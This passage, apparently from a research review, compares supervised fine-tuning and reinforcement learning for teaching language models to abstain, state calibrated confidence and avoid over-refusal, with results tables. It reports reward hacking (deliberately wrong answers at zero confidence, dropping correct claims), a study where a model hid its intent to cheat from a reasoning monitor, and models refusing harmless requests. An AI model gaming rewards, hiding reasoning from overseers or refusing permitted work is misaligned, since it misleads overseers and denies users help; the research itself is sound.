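The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Another model, o3-mini, made these by editing ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a key number or making a condition vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that 87% of the edits had worked. Abstaining earned a reward of 1 on these problems and 0 on the rest. The table compares ordinary RL with RL on the mixture.

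| Student | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Right on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

For three of the four models, the mixture raised abstention far above its original level. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems, which raised its abstention rate to about 90%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by less than 5 percentage points, though it fell by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on one small competition test. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. When half the problems were unanswerable, the Llama model's average accuracy fell from 36% to 25%.

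Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but the reward trains them only to spot problems that have no answer, and those are the same for every student. Let $u$ be the chance that a problem has no answer, and $p$ the student's chance of solving it if it has one. On average, abstaining earns $u$ and answering earns $(1-u)p$. If a problem is clearly answerable but too hard for the student, $u$ is zero and abstaining earns nothing, so the student should still guess.

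The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. A typical question asks where all aliens are located. A model that abstains on 99% of such questions may have good judgement, or it may abstain on nearly every factual question. Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on maths, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

Later work has repeated the remedy but not the original loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, reused the unanswerable problems and added trivia questions. Their reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for an abstention, so abstaining scored better on average only when the model's chance of being right was below 10%. Training raised Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on the unanswerable maths problems from 6% to 78%. On trivia, its wrong answers fell from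 66% to 19% while its right answers rose from 34% to 41%, so it wasn't abstaining indiscriminately.

The other model, MiMo, had already been trained with RL for reasoning, yet it abstained on 41% of the unanswerable maths problems before the new training began. The size of the hallucination tax therefore probably varies a good deal between models and training recipes.

The same researchers trained a student model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, correct abstentions fell to zero. This is a serious weakness, because the student's caution depended on one sentence in the prompt and did not survive a change of format. The models in the hallucination-tax experiments had such an instruction in every prompt, so their caution may depend on it too.

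### Rewards for stated confidence

An abstention reward builds in one threshold. A student that states its confidence leaves the choice to the user, who can ignore anything below 60% or below 95%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this with a method they call RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The student gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward is

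$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. If the student's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the student's average reward is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. If $p$ is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90% and 0.20 for stating 100%. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the student also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

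The reward for correctness is necessary. With the Brier score alone, a student that is right 60% of the time and honestly states 60% confidence averages −0.24. It could get a perfect 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* and found that it can arise during training on ordinary datasets.

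Some scoring rules can make deliberate errors worthwhile even when combined with a reward for correctness. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score favours honest confidence, but its penalties have no limit. Under a reward of 1 for correctness plus the logarithmic score, an honest student with a 50% chance of being right averages −0.19, while a deliberate error at zero confidence scores 0. The Brier score avoids this problem as long as its weight doesn't exceed that of the correctness reward.

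Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the thresholds above. Suppose the student states its confidence, and an examiner then picks a threshold $t$ at random. If the confidence is below $t$, the student counts as abstaining and scores 0. Otherwise, it scores 1 for a right answer and loses $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. When the examiner draws $t$ with probability density $2(1-t)$, which favours low thresholds, the average score is exactly the RLCR reward. Training on stated confidence therefore amounts to training on every abstention threshold at once.

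Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a reading test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They trained another copy on maths problems. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on the training subject and on other tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
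|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Maths** | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RL for correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Supervised stage, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

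Ordinary RL made calibration worse on unfamiliar tests. RLCR roughly halved the calibration error there, to 0.21, which is still large. Its error of 0.03 on HotpotQA is excellent, but this is partly due to the task, because a student model can detect that a paragraph is missing.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that RLCR students write before stating a confidence. When the researchers prompted the ordinary RL student to write the same analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR student to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09.

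### The disputed cost in accuracy

Damani and colleagues report that calibration comes with almost no loss of accuracy, and in their table RLCR is within a percentage point of ordinary RL on the training subjects. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. When they trained Qwen3-8B on maths, RLCR was 4.3% less accurate across five tests than their own method, which matched ordinary RL.

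They also prove that the two goals can conflict. If a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, the parameter change that most raises accuracy works against the one that most reduces calibration error. Shifting the model towards less confident answers lowers its average confidence, but those answers are more often wrong.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that the best possible student under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that the two goals can conflict during training. They address the conflict by rewarding the confidence statement and the reasoning separately, so that each reward changes only its own part of the text. The model can then lower its stated confidence without changing its answer. Separating the rewards cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

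Other results are mixed. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compared RLCR with ordinary RL on three tasks. The RLCR student's single best answer was right more often in medical diagnosis (55% against 50%) but slightly less often on HotpotQA (17% against 19%) and in programming (27% against 29%). The loss of accuracy seems to be small and to depend on the task.

### Finding the first abstentions

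RL can reinforce only what the student samples. A student that abstains 1% of the time never abstains in 92% of groups of eight attempts, so the reward for abstaining has no effect in those groups.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same obstacle with stated confidence. In three models, fewer than 5% of confidence statements were below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. If the student states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and earns $u_i$ on average when it does, the gradient on that statement's score before normalisation (its logit) is

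$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all its statements. Take a student that is right 20% of the time, and suppose it says "90%" in 99 cases out of 100 and "20%" in the other. Under the Brier score, the honest statement earns −0.16 and the overconfident one −0.65. The gradient towards honesty is about 0.005. It would be 0.12, about 25 times as large, if the student already used the two statements equally often.

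RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) without improving the model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the harder of two maths tests, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their solution is a stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL, built from the student's own attempts. The student answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The targets still average 40%, the same as the success rate. The researchers then balance the data so that every confidence level appears equally often. They train the student on the confidence statements from all the answers, but on the reasoning from only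 the correct ones. Adding this stage improved calibration with all five RL methods they tried, including RLCR, while accuracy stayed similar.

An SFT stage can also lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried one in which a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote analyses of uncertainty for 500 of the student's solutions. It gave the best calibration on both maths and other subjects, but accuracy on the other subjects was 7 points lower than with RLCR alone. They suspect the SFT stage made the model forget some of what it knew. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that supervised abstention training before RL can raise abstention recall if developers apply it carefully.

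Some students don't need this stage. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) started from fully post-trained Qwen3 models that could already say "I don't know", though they rarely did. RL alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's abstention rate to 55% on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. An instruction in the prompt or a larger share of unanswerable problems can also produce the first abstentions. The smallest model in the hallucination-tax experiments needed more unanswerable problems.

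### Collapse into constant abstention

A reward that makes abstaining worthwhile can also make it too attractive. Suppose a student solves 20% of a set of hard problems and could learn to solve 70%. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, answering now earns −0.6 on average. If the student can't yet tell which problems it will solve, RL pushes it towards abstaining on all of them. Once it stops attempting the problems, it produces no correct solutions to reinforce, so it never reaches 70%.

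The risk is greater because students learn to abstain faster than they learn to solve new kinds of problems. Abstaining takes only a few words that the model can already write, while solving a new kind of problem takes much more practice. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that MiMo's wrong answers on trivia fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its right answers increased mainly after that. MiMo did go on to improve, with a reward of only 0.1 for abstaining. The section on deferral describes a case in which training with a fallback collapsed.

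The obvious precaution is to keep the reward for abstaining modest. In the same paper on intellectual humility, moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also helps. Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response that contradicted none of the retrieved documents, including "I don't know". By the formula above, the confidence threshold for answering is then 100%, so a model that purely maximised reward would abstain unless it was certain. Their Qwen model still answered 45% of the PopQA questions, presumably because the drift penalty and the end of training kept the reward from taking full effect. It was right on 40% of the questions it attempted, up from 22%.

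### Avoiding errors by saying less

In a long answer, a student can avoid mistakes without abstaining by making fewer claims. Some rewards encourage this even when each claim is very likely to be true. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, and one with 15 claims only 46% of the time. A reward for answers without any errors therefore favours the shorter answer. Under the scheme of Kang and colleagues, which scores each claim separately, any claim more than 60% likely to be true is worth including.

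The table shows results from two studies that rewarded error-free answers. In the last two rows, the number of correct claims is the total number of claims multiplied by the published accuracy.

| Student and task | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, biographies (Chen and colleagues) | 30.0 → 13.6 | 8.8 → 8.6 |
| MiMo, questions about a supplied document (Wang, Yang and colleagues) | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 |
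| Qwen3-4B, questions about a supplied document (Wang, Yang and colleagues) | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 |

Almost all the claims the biography student dropped were errors, as we would expect if it could distinguish what it knew from what it didn't. MiMo raised its accuracy from 85% to 95% but dropped half of its correct claims, even though the reward included a small penalty for answers with too little detail. Both models would look successful if judged by accuracy alone.

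Chen and colleagues avoided the problem partly by choosing the right drift penalty. When they made it three times weaker, the student wrote very short, uninformative answers that contained few errors. They also tried rewarding the percentage of claims that the documents supported. With that reward, the student learned to pad its answers with true but irrelevant statements or to keep them vague, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 55% to 42%.

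Rewarding detail directly has the opposite drawback. Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded one student model for making as many claims as the original model did. The student wrote more but was the least accurate of the versions they compared.

### Rewards on the wording of reasoning

A developer might also try to encourage caution by scoring the reasoning a student model writes before its answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues had a judge model check every claim in both the reasoning and the answer. This helped on questions about a supplied document but hurt on open-ended factual ones. They suspect that the judge counted tentative steps as false claims, including steps the student later corrected. If so, the reward discouraged the student from writing down possibilities it hadn't yet checked.

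At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat (*Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, 2025). The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat, so anyone reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The researchers recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite their work as evidence that supervising reasoning directly can bring modest gains but may also encourage a model to game its reward.

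The OpenAI experiment is about cheating rather than doubt, but it suggests what could happen if developers rewarded cautious wording for its own sake. A bonus for writing "I'm not sure" is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the student gets the most reward by writing it every time. A penalty for doubtful language could stop the student from expressing doubt without stopping it from guessing. With RLCR, the reward for saying "40%" depends on whether the answer turns out to be right, so the student can't raise its average score by sounding more cautious than its accuracy justifies.

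## Abstention after imitation and after reinforcement

Most of the evidence so far comes from separate experiments on imitation and on reinforcement learning (RL), with different models and different tests. Five studies have trained the same models to abstain with both methods. For the RL, all five use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

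### Questions about dates

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, each with a long document to consult. One question is who was married to Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but in the dataset that marriage lasted from 1968 to 1974, so the right response is "No Answer".

One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the dataset's own short answers. A second copy began with SFT on about 2,100 worked answers by OpenAI's o1 and then went through reinforcement learning (RL), which failed without that first stage.

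On the easier version of TimeQA, the RL student recognised unanswerable questions 20% better than the SFT student. It still missed most of them, abstaining on 123 of 322, and abstained needlessly on 228 answerable questions. On the harder version, which uses vaguer dates such as "early 1980s", the result reversed and the RL student abstained too rarely.

The SFT student was a weak baseline. Its responses exactly matched the reference 2% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model and 43% for the RL student. Its training also didn't include o1's reasoning, so the RL student's lead may come as much from that reasoning as from RL.

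Zhou and colleagues then gave the students three unrelated tests. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests, and the researchers removed the right option from some of their questions. The table shows how often the students trained on the easier questions abstained.

| Student | SQuAD, unanswerable | SQuAD, answerable | MMLU, right option removed | HellaSwag, right option removed |
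|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83% | 71% | 8% | 15% |
| SFT | 69% | 45% | 12% | 18% |
| o1's reasoning, then RL | 1% | 0.3% | 3% | 2% |

Zhou and colleagues describe this as partial transfer for SFT and overconfidence for RL. On SQuAD, the SFT student abstained less than the original model but more selectively. The gap in abstention rate between unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 11 to 23 percentage points. The RL student almost stopped abstaining, but 24 of its 30 abstentions across the three tests were right, so it had kept some ability to tell when to abstain.

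### What the reward encouraged

The reward in this experiment was up to 2 for a right answer, 1 for a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. (A bonus for correct formatting was the same for every kind of response.) Answering therefore earns twice as much as in the hallucination-tax experiments, $2p(1-u)$ on average, where $u$ is again the chance that a question has no answer and $p$ the student's chance of finding an answer that exists. Abstaining still earns $u$, so it pays only when

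$$\frac{u}{1-u} > 2p.$$

A student that always finds an answer when one exists should abstain only if it is more than two-thirds sure that there is none. If it finds the answer only half the time, the threshold falls to 50%. Half of the 2 points came from word overlap with the reference answer, so near misses earned partial credit, which further favours answering.

The training data also favored answering, because only 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable. A student that couldn't tell which questions were answerable would get an average reward of 0.12 per question by always abstaining and $1.75p$ by always answering, where $p$ is the fraction of questions it gets right. Always answering is therefore better for any such student that is right more than 7% of the time.

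Zhou and colleagues also ran RL on a set in which half the questions were unanswerable. On this set, always abstaining earns 0.5 and always answering earns $p$, so a student that is initially right less than half the time does better by abstaining. After training, that student abstained on all 2,866 test questions. The algorithm and the reward were the same as before, so the overconfidence can't be an inherent result of RL. But because the reward for abstaining didn't change, the experiment doesn't show whether a better reward would have produced caution that carries over.

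### A teacher's explanations or a reward

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, varied the reward for abstaining. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to abstain on questions that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, and to explain what was wrong. They first trained it to imitate 4,600 worked answers by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They then used RL to train it on the maths problems from the hallucination-tax experiments, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

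Abstaining on an unanswerable problem earned 0.3, or 1 if the explanation was right. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Like the hallucination-tax reward, this one teaches a student only to spot faulty questions, and the −1 penalty discourages it even more from abstaining when it doesn't know the answer.

For comparison, the researchers trained another student with SFT alone, using as many training steps as the RL. Its training data also included DeepSeek-V3's worked answers to the RL problems. The table gives results on questions similar to those in the training data.

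| Training | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Right answers to answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| SFT on the first set | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| SFT on both sets | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| RL without SFT | 65.1% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| SFT, then RL | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| SFT, then RL without the −1 penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

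The student with extra SFT correctly abstained on 10 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than the RL student, and needlessly abstained on about 4 points more of the answerable ones, so its judgement was not clearly worse. RL's clearest advantage was in correct answers, where it led by 10 points. Removing the penalty for needless abstention changed the RL student's rate of needless abstention far more than replacing RL with SFT did.

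Most of the ability to explain why a question was unanswerable also came from imitation. The student trained by RL alone abstained on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but correctly identified the problem in only 8.5% of them, compared with 55.1% for the student trained by both imitation and RL.

Liang and colleagues tested the final model on two benchmarks it had not seen in training. On SelfAware, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but they report no figure for needless abstention. On Abstain-QA, abstention rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while needless abstention rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. Most of the 10.1-point gain came from questions about little-known people and things, and there was no gain on general exam questions. They compared the final model with the original model, not with the model after SFT, so the gains could come from either the teacher's examples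 or the reward.

### Labels from the student's own successes

The unanswerable questions discussed so far mostly have faults that any student could in principle notice. R-Tuning deals with facts that the student lacks, and its labels depend on how the starting model did on each question. In one version, the training target is the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the model was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In testing, "unsure" counts as an abstention.

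Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used that version in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had their starting model attempt each question 256 times, and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" only if every attempt failed.

Wei and colleagues compared this second version with RL that gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The two students were therefore trained under different rules about when to abstain. The researchers' version of R-Tuning counts a question as known if the model gets it right once in 256 attempts, while the RL reward favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The study's main score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is what the RL student was trained to maximise.

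They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows results when the students could consult retrieved documents. The last three columns each average results over the other three sets.

| Training | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: abstained | Others: right | Others: wrong | Others: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
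| None | 49% | 44% | 8% | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 51% | 49% | 0% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48% | 33% | 19% | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| RL, abstention scored as wrong | 60% | 40% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| RL, abstention scored 0 | 57% | 19% | 24% | 40% | 19% | 41% |

The two RL rows help answer the question left open by the TimeQA experiment. The student whose abstentions scored the same as wrong answers stopped abstaining, while the student whose abstentions scored better kept abstaining and also did so on new question sets. Since both students learned by RL, the difference came from the reward.

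R-Tuning taught the student to abstain on some CRAG questions, but the student abstained only half as often on the other sets, even though it was wrong more often there. The RL student abstained more where the questions were harder, as a properly cautious model would.

This result doesn't hold in every case. When Qwen2.5 7B had no documents to consult, it abstained on an average of 79% of questions across the four sets after R-Tuning and 69% after RL. The RL-trained model gave nearly twice as many right answers, 18.6% compared with 9.8%, but the R-Tuning model scored slightly higher on two of the four sets because it made fewer mistakes.

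### Abstention on unfamiliar tasks

Wei and colleagues also gave the Llama students school maths problems, a bigger change from their training than a new set of factual questions. The original model solved 83% of them and got 16% wrong. The R-Tuning student abstained on 91% and solved 2%. The RL student solved 85% and got 13% wrong.

Much of R-Tuning's collapse seems to come from the text it trained on. SFT on correct answers, with no abstention labels, also cut maths accuracy to 16%. Another SFT student trained on reasoning that the starting model had written, ending in either the correct answer or "I don't know". It still solved 80% of the maths problems, but it abstained on fewer than 1% and learned little caution on CRAG. SFT on a model's own text can therefore preserve its abilities without making it cautious.

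RL students can also collapse into abstaining on almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the student abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and gave no right answers. A check that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes the student look less reliable than it is, so abstaining looks like the better choice.

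An and Xu (2025) make the most closely matched comparison of imitation and reinforcement in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual fill-in-the-blank questions. A program sampled several answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If the answers fell into many groups, it treated the question as unknown to the model. They trained one student by SFT on labels made this way and another by RL on the same training data, with a reward based on the same measure.

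The score in the table combines two abilities, answering the questions the original model got right and abstaining on those it got wrong. It runs from 0 to 100 and is low if either ability is poor.

| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, RL | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of questions as in training | 76.6 | 73.9 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 47.7 | 65.0 | 45.4 | 72.0 |
| Web search questions (Natural Questions) | 40.0 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
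| School science (SciQ) | 31.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 |

Imitation (SFT) and reinforcement (RL) performed about equally on familiar questions, but RL did better in all six comparisons on unfamiliar ones. The SFT students failed mostly by abstaining too often. On trivia, the Llama model's share of correct answers was 68% before training, 24% after SFT and 47% after RL.

The difference was smaller for abstention alone. The RL students scored higher in four of the six comparisons on unfamiliar questions, twice by less than 2 points, and lower in the other two. So RL's advantage was mainly that its students gave up less often on questions they could answer. The RL student also answered unfamiliar questions more readily on TimeQA, but this was a fault there because it had nearly stopped abstaining.

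An and Xu also designed a finer reward. The student states whether it is sure of each answer, and the program checks whether at least half of the student's sampled answers agree with it. This improved the combined score on all the unfamiliar tests. But like the Brier score, it needed a separate reward for correct answers. Without one, the student marked improbable wrong answers "unsure" and so abstained on almost everything.

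### Better answers or better-placed abstentions

A student can lower its error rate by abstaining on the right questions or by giving better answers to the rest. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with a formula. Let $c$ be the share of questions that the student answers and $r_0$ the original model's error rate when it answers everything. The error rate among the answers given is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

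$G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30, including 24 it used to get wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects a net four of the remaining answers, 12 errors remain, or 17%. A tester who looked only at the final error rate might credit the whole improvement to abstention.

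Zhang and colleagues retrained R-Tuning and TruthRL from the same starting models on the same data. They used three models and three sets of factual questions, and tested each trained model on the set it had trained on. They compared both methods with an untrained model combined with a separate program that withheld its least certain answers. The program measured certainty by how well ten extra answers agreed, and withheld just enough answers to make the untrained model answer the same share of questions as the trained one. They also applied this filter to a model trained by RL for accuracy alone. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

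| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Untrained model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% |

R-Tuning did worse than the untrained model with a filter in all nine combinations, while TruthRL did better in eight. These results support Wei and colleagues' ranking of the two methods, even with the other version of R-Tuning.

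But TruthRL chose when to abstain no better than the filter did. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% of the filter's. TruthRL did better overall because it answered better, and accuracy training plus a filter nearly matched it. The Abstain-R1 results fit this explanation, since RL's clearest gain there was also in right answers. Still, the TruthRL student learned to choose its abstentions about as well as the filter, which needs ten extra answers per question.

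The retraining also shows that an RL student doesn't necessarily abstain at the threshold its reward implies. Zhang and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With an abstention reward of −1, the students answered almost everything. At −0.9, a student should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right, yet the share of questions answered fell abruptly. Raising the reward further, up to 0, where the threshold is 50%, made little difference.

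GRPO's reward scaling probably contributes to this. It divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, so if a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, a reward difference of 0.1 between them has the same effect as a difference of 1. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, however, abstention rose more smoothly, from 15% to 24% to 34% as the reward for abstaining went from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5.

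### The comparisons side by side

Only An and Xu's experiment comes close to varying the training method alone. The table lists the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, in that order.

| Study and students | SFT targets | RL reward | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | The dataset's answers | Up to 2; 0; 1 if there is no answer, otherwise 0 | RL better on easy questions, too few abstentions on hard ones | SFT kept some abstention, RL almost none | **Route, reasoning and data:** only the RL student saw o1's work |
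| Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | DeepSeek-V3's worked answers | 1; 0; 0.3 to 1 if there is no answer, otherwise −1 | SFT on both sets abstained more, RL answered better | RL compared only with the original model | **Route and reasoning:** the teacher's or the student's own |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Correct answers, or "I don't know" after 256 failures | 1; −1; 0 | RL better | RL better with Llama, mixed with Qwen without documents | **Route, labels and reasoning** |
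| An and Xu, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Labels from agreement among the student's answers | Based on the same agreement | About equal | RL better in all six comparisons | **Mainly the route** |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers marked "sure" or "unsure" | 1; −1; 0 | RL better relative to the same filter | Not tested | **Route and labels** |

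## Refusal and over-refusal after imitation and after reinforcement

In the abstention experiments, students trained by reinforcement learning (RL) often did better because they abstained less often on questions they could answer. The equivalent mistake with refusals is over-refusal, in which the student refuses harmless requests. Most over-refusal happens because these requests resemble the harmful ones the student learned to refuse, not because the student lacks knowledge.

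### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked three small models through a common form of safety training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. By the end, the two larger models resisted more than 90% of toxic prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones also rose above 20%. The two rates rose together throughout training. For a while, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing an ordinary question such as what happens when a hurricane forms.

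A standard approximation shows why this happens. Suppose a small training step of size $\eta$ makes the refusal $r$ more likely for a harmful request $x$. Its effect on another request $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x).$$

A request's gradient is the change in the model's parameters that would make refusing that request more likely. If the network processes two requests in much the same way, their gradients point in similar directions, so training it to refuse one also makes it refuse the other. This can happen with a question about how to "terminate" people one dislikes and one about how to eliminate jobs at a company. Lu and colleagues measured a version of this similarity between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes. It started high and stayed high during SFT, so the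 models had learned to refuse without learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

RL can also make the student more likely to refuse other requests. Each refusal it samples has the same effect on other requests as in SFT, multiplied by the refusal's score minus the baseline. If the training prompts include harmless requests, refusing them scores below the baseline, so the effect reverses and discourages over-refusal. SFT can get a similar benefit from training on harmless requests with helpful answers.

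Lu and colleagues' own remedy is an extra stage before safety training. This stage pushes apart the model's internal activity on toxic prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble them. They report that it reduces over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability. The harmless prompts for this stage came from XSTest, one of their five over-refusal tests, so only the other four test the model on unfamiliar requests.

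### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the shared features in the wording. They call whatever remains of a harmful training request after the harm is removed a "refusal trigger". For instance, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "can you help me" and the innocent activity of making a video. SFT teaches the model to associate refusal with the whole request, including its harmless parts.

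In one test, GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training request as a harmless one that kept as much of the original as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally getting documents out of a filing cabinet. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed still refused 4% of these rewrites. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% on looser rewrites, which dropped details such as the cabinet.

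The researchers also compared internal activity in a second model, Llama 2. By this measure, the ordinary requests that the model refused after training were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

Xue and colleagues then trained the Llama 3 model with SFT and with RL. The RL used a rule to check whether each response was harmful and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They ran each method once with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the harmless examples, and once with 248 examples built from the triggers. The table shows how often the students refused harmless requests and failed to refuse harmful ones, averaged over three tests.

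| Training | Harmless examples | School maths refused | General requests refused | Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 83% |
| SFT | General | 96% | 57% | 96% | 100% | 0.5% |
| SFT | Trigger-based | 1% | 21% | 56% | 59% | 4% |
| RL | General | 0% | 7% | 67% | 98% | 3% |
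| RL | Trigger-based | 0% | 4% | 18% | 57% | 13% |

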